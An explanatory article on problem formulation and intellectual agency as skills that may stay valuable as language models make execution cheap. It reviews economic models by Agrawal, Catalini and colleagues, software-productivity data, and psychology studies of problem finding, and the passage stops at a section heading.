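# Intellectual agency and problem formulation as human skills in work with language models

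## What is meant by problem formulation and intellectual agency?

Problem formulation means turning a vague concern into a question with a stated goal, scope, constraints and test of success. Psychologists and management scholars studied it long before large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, made it a popular subject. These models are very good at answering questions that are already well defined. Many people who write about the future of work have concluded that forming the questions will be the human part of the job, and that people who do it well will stay valuable. The broader ability to start and direct an inquiry is sometimes called intellectual agency, though that phrase has other meanings.

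The claim depends on a distinction between well-posed and ill-posed problems. A well-posed problem has a goal, rules about which steps are allowed, and a way to recognise a solution. Solving a system of equations is a standard example. An ill-posed problem lacks at least one of these, so whoever works on it has to supply what is missing. For example, "Make the city's buses better" doesn't specify for whom, at what cost, or how to tell whether they have improved.

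### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Language models answer well-posed questions cheaply and well.
2. Much valuable work is not well posed.
3. Posing such work, and steering it afterwards, takes skills that people have.
4. Language models lack those skills.
5. When one input to a job becomes cheap, the skills that complement it (those it makes more useful) rise in value.

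Therefore, these skills will keep people valuable at work.

Premise 5 often goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. People could be the only ones able to pose good questions and still not be paid much for it. Premises 3 and 4 can also fail separately. If most people frame problems badly, the argument gains little from models doing so too. Premise 4 could mean that models cannot do this or that they do it worse than a competent person. The first claim is much harder to defend, and the argument needs only the second, for as long as it stays true. Premise 2 is plausible but vague, since the people who assert it rarely put a number on "much".

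Premise 1 is on the firmest ground. The mathematicians Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, recount how Levent Alpöge announced on November 20, 2026 that he and the model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge released some seventeen million lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and a day later two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proved the standard statement. The hypothesis was about as well posed as a question can be, with one precise statement and a mechanical test for any proposed proof. (This is evidence about ability; it says little about how cheap the answer was.)

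### Where the claim comes from

The idea that questions matter more than answers is much older than AI. Its classic statement is in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), where Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld discuss Galileo's plan for measuring the speed of light. Two people stand a mile apart with covered lanterns. The first uncovers his lantern, the second uncovers his on seeing the light, and the delay gives the speed. The plan was sound but unworkable in practice, because Galileo would have had to detect intervals of about a hundred-thousandth of a second. He had posed the problem without solving it, and Einstein and Infeld comment that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution".

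Einstein and Infeld add that the solution may be "merely a matter of mathematical or experimental skill". Their own example, Galileo's attempt to measure the speed of light, fits poorly with "merely". The first measurement on Earth came some 250 years later, when Fizeau replaced the second person in Galileo's experiment with a mirror, an improvement they are surprised Galileo missed. Rømer had earlier obtained a rougher figure from astronomy. Throughout that time, the question was known but the skill to answer it was scarce. The passage is also about what counts as an advance in science, and it makes no claim about whose work will be worth paying for.

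In 1973 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon distinguished well-structured from ill-structured problems, which gave the subject its technical vocabulary. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, apply his distinction to language models. They argue that models are increasingly good at well-structured tasks such as derivations and code, while much of the difficulty of research lies in working out which problems deserve attention and how to frame them. They base the claim about research on reports from experienced researchers rather than a test, and they leave open whether AI might acquire this ability.

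The argument for problem formulation took its current form in reaction to prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to get good responses from a model. In 2023, when commentators were promoting prompt engineering as the job of the future, the marketing professor Oguz Acar argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that it was not. Acar (2024) makes the case more fully in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, which defines problem formulation as establishing a problem's focus, scope and parameters. He gives two reasons why it should outlast prompting. First, formulation comes before prompting, and even a well-worded prompt fails if the problem is unclear. Second, AI systems were already getting better at inferring what users meant and at writing their own prompts.

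That second reason also counts against Acar's claim that formulation will last. One of Acar's examples is a method in which the AI system draws out what the user wants, and a system that can do this has already taken over a little of the formulation. Acar's evidence consists of illustrations, mostly from marketing, so the claim is a forecast.

AI leaders then gave the idea a wide audience. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter*, reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a January 2025 podcast that working out what to ask would matter more than working out the answer. Altman called this the "kind of dumb version" of his point. His company sells AI models that produce answers, so he also has an obvious interest in a future where its customers still matter.

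The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2026) gives the most careful short version in *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025*, where he divides almost every valuable task into asking the right question, execution and evaluation. He argues that AI is making execution cheap, so value shifts to its complements, asking and evaluating, and many workers will become "Chief Question Officers" who direct fleets of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out many steps by themselves). This is premise 5 stated outright. His scheme also puts more weight on checking than the slogan about questions does, because someone has to judge whether the agents succeeded.

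The historian Cohen (2026) defends premise 4 in *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?* with the example of Benoît Mandelbrot, who asked in 1967 how long the coast of Britain is. The answer depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the inlets, and Mandelbrot went on to develop fractal geometry from that oddity. Cohen thinks that a language model trained only on pre-1967 writing would never have been curious about the coast. He may be right, but this is a thought experiment. When he wrote in February 2026, he could still describe AI's record on unsolved mathematics as mixed, but by November that description was out of date. He also observed that people had posed the questions the machines were answering, which is true of the Riemann hypothesis as well.

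### A phrase without a settled meaning

Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, cite a review that counted at least thirteen terms for problem finding and related concepts. They use "problem finding" for a two-step process of discovering that a problem exists and then defining it. Problem formulation, as defined above, is mostly the second step, but it depends on somebody having noticed that something was wrong. Sabbah and Li also disagree with the strong form of premise 4. They argue that people explore few alternatives and settle on solutions too early, and that models can help by proposing other framings, but they want human judgment to remain decisive.

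"Judgment" is a broader term, which Brynjolfsson uses for knowing what to ask, why it matters and whether the result is any good. Economists also use a narrower term, "opportunity judgment", for the ability to see that something could be started or improved.

"High agency", a favourite phrase in the technology industry, refers to temperament more than skill. It describes someone who acts without waiting for instructions. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman also groups agency with traits of temperament, predicting that "agency, willfulness, and determination" will be extremely valuable. In the longer passage that BGR quoted at the time, he adds that deciding correctly what to do will have huge value. Determination and good judgment about what to do don't always go together, since a determined person can spend years on a badly framed question.

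"Intellectual agency" is the least settled term. Hadari and Koberda use it for taking part in intellectual life, which includes having a say in which questions a community investigates and what standards it uses to assess the answers. They defend it even in an imagined future where humans can never reach the frontier of mathematics, arguing that thinking is part of a flourishing life and that present generations owe future ones the chance to learn how. They do not claim that humans alone are competent in any domain, so a reader could accept their whole case for intellectual agency and still reject premise 4 and the conclusion about jobs. New Savanna's *Pulling things together about creativity & LLMs* (2026) uses the phrase more personally. The blogger finds that chatbots have increased his own sense of intellectual agency, to the point where being an outsider is an advantage.

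The term "agency" on its own is no better defined. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) propose seven dimensions, each a matter of degree, rather than look for one definition. These include having goals, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from the gap between expectations and outcomes, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner scores low on these dimensions, but above zero. In their July 2026 update, they observe that today's AI agents mostly get their end goals from people and choose only the sub-goals and plans, but they see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this.

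The five premises depend on a narrower sense of intellectual agency than any of these. In this sense, it is the capacity to set and steer one's own inquiry, which means framing the problem, choosing how to approach it, weighing the results and changing course after mistakes.

### Four capacities in one example

That definition covers four capacities: defining the problem, choosing methods and parameters, combining different kinds of evidence, and recovering from error. The list is not standard, but similar ones exist. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), which proposes one criterion of intelligence for humans and machines, includes recognising that a question is ill posed, judging which problems are worth posing, and revising attempts that fail. The list also makes premise 4 a stronger claim than it is in Brynjolfsson's version, because much of the choosing of methods belongs to what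 he calls execution, which he thinks AI is already good at.

An invented example illustrates the four. A mayor asks whether the city's retraining scheme works. Of the 1,000 people who enrolled, 600 finished. A year later, 420 of the finishers and 100 of the 400 dropouts had jobs. In a comparison group of 1,000 similar people who never enrolled, 500 had jobs.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
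| How many finishers have jobs? | 420 ÷ 600 | 70% |
| How many of those who enrolled have jobs? | 520 ÷ 1,000 | 52% |
| How much better did enrolled people do than similar people outside the scheme? | 52% − 50% | 2 points |
| How much did finishers gain, if dropouts gained nothing? | 20 ÷ 600 | 3.3 points |

*Defining the problem* means choosing among these rows, and arithmetic can't settle the choice because all four answers are correct. A contractor who wants the scheme renewed will like the 70%, but people who finish courses tend to be people who would have found work anyway. If the whole gain of 20 jobs went to finishers, 400 of the 600 would have had jobs without the scheme. The mayor needs the third row, and probably a cost as well, to decide whether to keep paying. At $2,000 a place the scheme costs $2 million, which is about $4,800 for each finisher in work, or $100,000 for each job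 that would not otherwise exist.

*Choosing methods and parameters* means deciding whom to compare with, how long to wait, what counts as a job and how much uncertainty to accept. The last choice matters a great deal here because, with 1,000 people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points either way, so the data fit anything from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 6.4. The city would need roughly 9,800 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points. An analyst can calculate the sample size needed before collecting any data.

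*Combining unlike evidence* becomes necessary when the analyst interviews thirty of the dropouts. Several say they left because they had found work, but the job records list three-quarters of dropouts as unemployed. There is no formula for weighing the interviews against a thousand database entries. Perhaps the people who agreed to talk were the successful ones, or perhaps the records are wrong.

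*Recovering from error* starts when the analyst takes the second possibility seriously and goes back to the source of the data. The records for enrolled people cover only employers inside the city, while the comparison group's come from a statewide register. Checking everyone against the statewide register finds 60 more people in work, all of them dropouts who had taken jobs outside the city. Now 580 of the 1,000 have jobs and the gain is 8 points, with a margin of error that no longer includes zero. Each extra job costs $25,000 instead of $100,000. The figure for finishers is still 70%, so an analyst who had settled on asking only about finishers would have had no reason to check the records.

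## Why would cheap answers make good questions worth more?

The analyst who examined the retraining scheme chose which comparison mattered and also did the sums. If a language model now does the sums for almost nothing, choosing the comparison may seem to have become more valuable. That inference is premise 5, an economic claim.

Two things are complements if making one cheaper or more plentiful raises the value of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value. One tool can complement some skills and substitute for others. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses the example of the spreadsheet, which arrived in the late 1970s. Bookkeepers had spent long hours recalculating figures whenever an assumption changed. Spreadsheets took over that work, substituting for the bookkeepers' skill at it, but they also made accountants and analysts far more productive.

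A complement isn't always expensive, though. Cheaper printers make paper more useful, but paper stays cheap as long as mills can easily make more of it. Cheap answers can lead to high pay for people who ask good questions only if their skill complements the models and is hard to find.

### A worker who keeps finding improvements

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) formalizes premise 5 with a model of a worker who improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round, the worker spots something worth improving with probability γ. If so, the worker makes the improvement, gains M from it and moves on to the next round. The work stops the first time the worker spots nothing.

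The skill behind γ is opportunity judgment. They connect it to research on problem finding, and quote Einstein and Infeld on formulating problems.

Let V be the expected value of the whole process. With probability γ the worker gains M and then faces the same prospects again, which are worth V. Otherwise the worker gains nothing more. So V = γ(M + V), which rearranges to

V = γM/(1 − γ).

The worker can expect to make γ/(1 − γ) improvements, which is 1 when γ is 0.5, 4 when γ is 0.8 and 9 when γ is 0.9. When γ is close to 1, small differences in it change this number a lot, because each improvement also gives the worker a chance of finding the next one.

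M is the value of an improvement minus the cost of the effort put into it. Implementation skill, the ability to carry out a specified task, makes each hour of effort more productive. In the model, a tool improves the results of a given effort, lowers its cost, or both. The tool also reduces what the worker gains from trying a little harder. A designer with drafting software therefore puts less effort into each revision and still ends up with a higher M. In a version of the model with explicit formulas, a worker with half the implementation skill gets twice the boost from the tool, so the tool narrows the advantage of implementation skill.

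Agrawal and colleagues don't work through a numerical example, so this one is invented. Ana has γ = 0.5, Ben has γ = 0.8, and they are equally good at implementation.

| | Ana's V | Ben's V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, M = 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Tool doubles M | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Tool doubles M and supplies γ = 0.9 to everyone | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Tool doubles M and spots half of what each worker misses | 6 | 18 | 12 |

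The second row illustrates premise 5 with numbers. The tool doesn't improve Ben's ability to spot opportunities, but it makes each opportunity worth more, and Ben already finds more of them.

In the third row, the tool does the spotting as well. Both workers are much better off than before, and Ben's advantage has disappeared. The formula is the same in every row, so the conclusion that good judgment gains value depends on what happens to γ. Agrawal and colleagues hold γ fixed, as they say in a footnote to their first example. They add that workers might put in more effort overall if the tool did improve opportunity judgment, but they don't discuss what would happen to the gap between workers. In their 2019 paper, they made a related assumption more openly, that only humans can exercise judgment, by which they meant working out how good or bad each outcome would be.

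The fourth row is my reason for not treating the third as the whole story.

There the tool finds half of the opportunities that each worker would have missed, which raises γ from 0.5 to 0.75 for Ana and from 0.8 to 0.9 for Ben. The gap doubles again, to 12, although Ben's lead falls from a ratio of 4:1 to 3:1. So a tool that finds problems wipes out the value of finding them only when people add nothing to what it finds. A useful experiment would therefore test whether people notice things that models miss, as well as whether models can find anything worthwhile.

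In the general version of the model, opportunities get harder to find as the work goes on and later gains count for less, so the earliest opportunities matter most. The probability of noticing that something could be started at all multiplies the value of everything that follows. This probability is the part of the model closest to problem formulation.

Agrawal and colleagues also cite research by Teodoridis on how Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap machine-vision device, affected scientists. Specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who were better at seeing uses for the device gained more. In that case, the tool could not supply γ.

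### When does knowing what to do gain value?

Knowing which action is best in a given situation, which Agrawal and colleagues call "payoff judgment", is different from noticing an opportunity. Suppose a bank's software estimates a 5% chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Somebody still has to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and how bad it would be to let a thief through.

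Payoff judgment complements a tool only if the worker succeeds more often with the tool than without it, even after easing off. Suppose a successful piece of work is worth 10 to someone who always knows how to use it, and a worker succeeds 60% of the time unaided. Raising that worker's chance of using a success properly by 10 percentage points is then worth 0.6 per attempt. If the tool lifts the success rate to 75%, the same gain in judgment is worth 0.75. But if the worker relaxes so much that the success rate drops to 50%, the gain is worth only 0.5. The worker may still be better off in that case because the tool saves a great deal of effort, but judgment is worth less than it was without the tool.

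This is a problem for the broad claim that "judgment" will be the valuable human skill. In the model, a better tool always raises the value of opportunity judgment if γ is fixed, but it may raise or lower the value of payoff judgment.

In this model, inequality can shrink and then grow as tools improve. Suppose Ana is now a much better implementer than Ben, with M = 10 to his 1. Without a tool, she produces 10 and he produces 4. A modest tool helps the weaker implementer more, raising M to 11 for her and 3 for him, so they produce 11 and 12. A very good tool makes implementation skill irrelevant and gives them both M = 15. Ana then produces 15 and Ben 60, so the gap between them has gone from 6 to 1 to 45.

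Agrawal and colleagues derive this fall and rise in inequality for a whole workforce, assuming that pay tracks the value a worker produces. Inequality falls at first only if workers differ enough in implementation skill compared with how much they differ in opportunity judgment. If everyone implements equally well, it rises from the start. They suggest that the early studies of AI at work, most of which found the largest gains among weaker workers, captured the first phase, when inequality falls.

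A newer result fits the second phase better. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, found that experienced software developers became more productive with AI and moved more readily into new kinds of programming, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. But experience is a poor proxy for opportunity judgment, because experienced developers may also gain more by noticing sooner when the AI's code is wrong.

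### Why better tools might slow automation

The last and most surprising result of Agrawal and colleagues' model is that better tools can make full automation less likely. They reason that an automated system relies on judgment somebody fixed in advance, so it adapts less well than a person and finds only a fraction of the opportunities a person would.

A worker with γ = 0.8 makes 4 improvements on average, and a machine with 90% of that γ, or 0.72, makes about 2.6. To match the worker, the machine has to gain about 1.56 times as much from each improvement. If a better tool doubles what the worker gains per improvement, the gain the machine needs also doubles.

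The comparison is weak because the tool improves while the machine does not. The same progress in AI would normally improve both, and it could also shrink the machine's handicap in judgment. By definition, the machine in the model can equal the person's judgment but never exceed it. One of the paper's historical examples shows that automation can be slow and still be completed, since the telephone company AT&T fully automated call switching after nearly a century.

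### What if checking is the scarce skill?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply directly to this model. They argue that AI agents are taking over the kinds of judgment that Agrawal and colleagues reserve for people. An agent can search through combinations of known ideas to find opportunities, and they expect that it will soon be able to simulate the results of different actions and choose the best. On their account, the important distinction is whether anyone can measure the results of the work. People will eventually automate any work whose results they can measure, however prestigious it is. Verification, the work of checking whether the output is correct and does what somebody wanted, will stay scarce.

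Their model depends on two costs, the first of which is the cost to automate a task. In the simple version, this is the task's difficulty, ranked from 0 to 1, divided by the available computing power. A firm automates every task for which this cost is less than a worker's wage. The share of tasks worth automating therefore doubles whenever computing power doubles, until it reaches 100%.

The second is the cost to verify:

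cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience.

Feedback time is how long it takes to discover a mistake. It may be milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from running and years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens the wait because experts can often foresee how something will turn out. A checker with twice the experience halves the cost at the same wage but raises it by half at three times the wage. The formula does not include computing power.

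A firm pays for checking only when the cost fits its budget. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether the cost of automating them and the cost of checking them are each within their limits. The shares below are invented and assume that firms can afford to check half of all tasks, however hard those tasks are to automate.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Share when AI can cheaply do 30% of tasks | Share at 60% |
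|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 15% | 30% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 15% | 30% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 35% | 20% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 35% | 20% |

One more doubling of computing power would empty the bottom two rows and leave half of all work automated and unchecked. The safe zone includes early uses of AI such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Catalini and colleagues observe that people can check these in seconds. A large program that passes all its tests but has a hidden security flaw belongs in the risky zone. Firms may release it anyway, because they collect the savings while others bear much of the harm.

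Catalini and colleagues claim that verification will stay human, which is partly true by definition. When people find a way to measure whether work is right, such as an automatic test for a program, Catalini and colleagues reclassify that check as execution. The human part is then whatever nobody has learned to measure yet, which could be large or tiny. They also expect AI checkers to share the blind spots of the AI systems they check. That is a reasonable worry, but they assume the size of this effect in their model rather than estimating it.

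A well-formulated problem includes a test of success. In this theory, a good test makes answers easier to check, which can move a task from the risky zone to the safe one, but it also makes the task easier to automate. Catalini and colleagues describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts' corrections and labels become training data for the systems that replace them. Someone who is good at turning vague concerns into testable questions may similarly leave fewer vague concerns to work on, at least in fields where the same ones keep coming back.

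### How could evidence separate the two theories?

Both theories predict that execution will become cheap and that experts in fields with slow, unclear feedback will do well for some time. Data on those experts, such as corporate strategists or senior scientists, would therefore not distinguish between the theories.

Work that needs ideas but gets quick results would be a better test of these two views. Someone who thinks up online advertisements, for example, learns within days which ones people clicked on. If Agrawal and colleagues are right, better tools should increase the premium for people who are good at choosing what to try next. If Catalini and colleagues are right, agents should generate and test the ideas themselves, and the premium should collapse.

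A firm could also run an experiment in which some teams get better-chosen tasks, others get more time from skilled checkers, and all use the same AI tools, then compare how much finished work the teams produce. Large gains from better tasks would suggest that γ limits the teams' output, and large gains from extra checking would support Catalini and colleagues.

Each theory assumes there is something AI will fail to learn. Holding γ fixed looks like the riskier assumption as agents begin to do more of a project on their own. But the alternative assumes that agents will master judgment while remaining poor at checking one another, which is also far from certain.

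### The value of a skill and the number of people paid for it

Posing problems could become much more valuable without many people earning a living from it. Suppose a firm employs 100 people to complete 100 projects a year. Each project takes one person a year, with a tenth of that time spent posing the problem, eight-tenths carrying out the work and a tenth checking it. If AI now carries out the work for free, each project takes only a fifth of a year. Each employee can complete five projects a year instead of one, so their skill at posing and checking is worth far more. But the firm needs only 20 employees to complete the same 100 projects.

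The other 80 keep their jobs only if customers order more. If lower prices bring in five times as many orders, the firm still needs 100 people, but if orders only double, it needs 40. Neither theory settles which will happen, because that depends on demand.

Catalini and colleagues expect that one person will be able to do what used to take a funded start-up. *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), a set of slides for a town hall held by a California state senator, shows the traditional pyramid of jobs becoming a "sandwich", with people who set goals on top, agents in the middle, and people who check the work and take responsibility for it at the bottom. The slides do not give the number of people needed in each layer. Checking puts some limit on how few people a firm needs, because a person who can judge one agent's work may not have time to judge a hundred. Posing problems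 may have no such limit, since a hundred agents can work on one good question.

### Where is the bottleneck in software?

Software offers good evidence because AI took over much of the execution early and developers leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed over the following 30 weeks. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish a task on their own. The table gives their combined effect.

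| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | about 1,630% |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% |

The gains shrink at almost every step towards a finished product. Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is a little unfair, because the figure for releases excludes the most independent agents, which cannot issue releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is still far more than releases.

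Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that these two inputs are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort, and above one, enough code could make up for any shortage of effort. By their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59%, and releases, four stages later, by about 9%. The agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving along the chain as the tools improve.

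These results are good evidence that something other than writing code limits how much software people finish, but they do not show what. The human effort in the model includes reviewing code, coordinating with colleagues and making design decisions, and the data do not separate them. A shortage of good ideas about what to build would produce much the same pattern as a shortage of time to check the code.

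The figure for releases is also the least reliable in the table. To calculate a percentage change, the researchers had to drop everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting a tool. That excluded most of the sample, including anyone whom AI helped to ship a first product. The effect ranged from 29% for people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to roughly zero for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's equivalent. Everyone in the sample had adopted their tools by the end of 2025, so the study does not cover the stronger agents of 2026.

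Demirer and colleagues then looked at app releases. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025's agents to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps were worse or users had no more attention to give. If the apps were worse, their makers may have misjudged what was worth building, a failure of opportunity judgment, but if attention was the limit, even a well-chosen idea would have struggled to find users.

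## What makes these four tasks hard for people?

In both theories of where value will go, the work around execution is scarce. The usual explanation is that people fail more often at defining a problem, choosing methods, combining evidence and recovering from error than at carrying out a specified task. Psychologists and statisticians have tested people on all four of these skills, mostly before language models existed. Their studies can show that people struggle, or that equally qualified people reach different answers. But few researchers have compared these tasks with the rest of a job, which they would need to do to show that these are the hardest part.

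### Defining the problem

According to Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, a fully well-structured problem needs a definite test for solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to represent every state and move in advance, and to predict exactly what each move will do in the real world. All of this must take a feasible amount of computation. Hardly any problems meet these requirements. Chess has fixed rules and, in principle, a best move in every position, but nobody can calculate it. Players rely on rough judgments, see what the opponent does, and then have a new problem to solve. Simon concludes that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that nearly all problems are ill structured until someone prepares them for solving.

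His main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a few needs and a budget, "which the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2". Most other requirements occur to the architect along the way. For example, planning the heating leads to the question of how cold the winters get. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured piece of the job, but the job as a whole keeps changing. The architect may also forget the reasons for an earlier decision and undo it while working on another piece, so the finished house may break a requirement that an earlier draft met.

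Simon accepts that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. But he rejects the stronger claim that structuring is the only real work. He and Allen Newell had argued that if it were, someone facing a series of similar tasks would find only the first one difficult, because the same structure would serve for the rest. In a book of chess puzzles, however, the later puzzles are still hard. Simon offers no measurements of how the effort divides.

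The best-known attempt to measure problem formulation is a 1971 study by the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels, which appears again in Csikszentmihalyi's *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014). They asked 31 male art students, one at a time, to choose from 27 objects, arrange them and draw a still life. An observer recorded how many objects each student handled before drawing, how unusual his choices were and how closely he explored them. Three more measures covered the drawing stage, including how far the drawing departed from the arrangement on the table. Five artists and critics rated the drawings without knowing whose they were. The table gives the correlations between the measures and these ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

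| Measure | Originality | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration before drawing (three measures combined) | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Exploration while drawing (three measures combined) | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Departures from the arrangement while drawing | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Students who explored more before they started made more original drawings. Exploration was much more weakly linked to craftsmanship, so these students were not simply better at drawing. But the best single predictor of originality came from the drawing stage. With only 31 students, the true correlation behind the 0.54 could lie anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.75. The judges also agreed poorly, partly because one of them equated originality with honesty and naivety. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warn against concluding that handling many objects causes originality.

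The follow-ups made the study famous. Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, reports that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation, and that eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art altogether. (He also says the students had one hour to draw, but the original paper says there was no time limit.) *Finding the Muse* (1994) observes that success took much more than being inclined to find problems, and that gregarious people who could withstand the pressures of the art world did better. After 18 years, Csikszentmihalyi found some of the most gifted students working in real estate or remodelling houses. Women at the school had outscored the men on creativity tests, yet none of the women had become known as an artist, while at least half a dozen of the men were getting established.

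Later research found a weaker relationship. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants and estimated a correlation of 0.22. That accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in creativity, compared with 29% for the correlation of 0.54 among the art students. Results varied widely between studies, depending on the participants' age, the field and the creativity test.

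Research on expertise shows more clearly what people learn when they get better at framing. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. Both groups made about eight and a half piles on average. The undergraduates put problems about blocks on ramps in one pile and problems about spinning discs in another. The PhD students sorted by the principle behind the solution, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even when the objects had nothing in common. They also took longer, about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30.

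Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the principles varied separately, including a pair that were identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the problems by object. A physics professor, who had already spent a long time thinking about how to solve them, put 19 of the 20 under the intended principle. A fourth-year undergraduate recognised some principles but split the force problems by object. The second study describes only a few people, and even the first is very small. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task in three large classes, and their findings contrasted with the originals.

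If the pattern is roughly right, recognising what kind of problem one has depends on knowing how to solve problems of that kind. A person who has never used conservation of energy is unlikely to recognise a problem that calls for it. Framing is then less likely to be a general talent that people could keep while machines take over the technical knowledge.

Sometimes most of the difficulty in a problem is finding the right representation. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the board? Most people start trying arrangements, and there are far too many to check. But the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

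Kaplan and Simon (1990), in *In Search of Insight*, describe a graduate student who spent 18 hours on this puzzle, filled 61 pages of a notebook and still failed. When they gave other people different versions of the board, those whose squares were labelled "bread" and "butter" solved it in about half the time of those with a blank board, because the words drew attention to the pairing. Many who succeeded had noticed that the squares left over after each failed attempt were always the same colour. According to *What makes an insight problem?*, this was a rare case in which a theory of ordinary step-by-step problem solving could explain a sudden insight.

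A good representation isn't always enough, though. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* describes an experiment in which 168 people tried to turn five matchstick squares into four by moving three sticks. Neither a hint that helped them see the figure differently nor a hint about where to search made much difference by itself.

### Choosing methods and parameters

In three studies, the organizers gave many research teams both the question and the data. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) had teams test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) used one set of brain scans, with nine predictions to confirm or reject. *Observing Many Researchers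 Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) used international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies.

| Study | Teams | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues | 29 | 20 teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and 9 did not; odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93 |
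| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | 70 | On five of the nine predictions, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant result |
| Breznau and colleagues | 73 | Of about 1,250 estimates, 25% were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive and the rest neither |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that skin tone made no difference, so the estimates in the referee study ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly triple the odds. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. In the brain-scan project, no two teams followed the same procedure, and even teams with very similar intermediate results sometimes reached opposite conclusions.

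All these teams could run the software, so differences in basic technical ability probably explain little of the spread. Their disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of them made a mistake, because none of the three projects had a known correct answer and several of the methods may have been defensible.

Some of the trouble may also have come from the question itself, before anyone chose a method. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card data and attributed the variation in results to the question's ambiguity. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could mean either that such players receive more cards or that referees treat them differently from otherwise identical players. Each reading calls for different controls. Once Auspurg and Brüderl fixed one precise meaning,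 the results varied only within a narrow range. This is good evidence that problem formulation matters, since the organisers believed their question was clear.

It doesn't explain everything, however. Breznau and colleagues catalogued every decision they could identify in their teams' work, and those decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results.

### Combining unlike evidence

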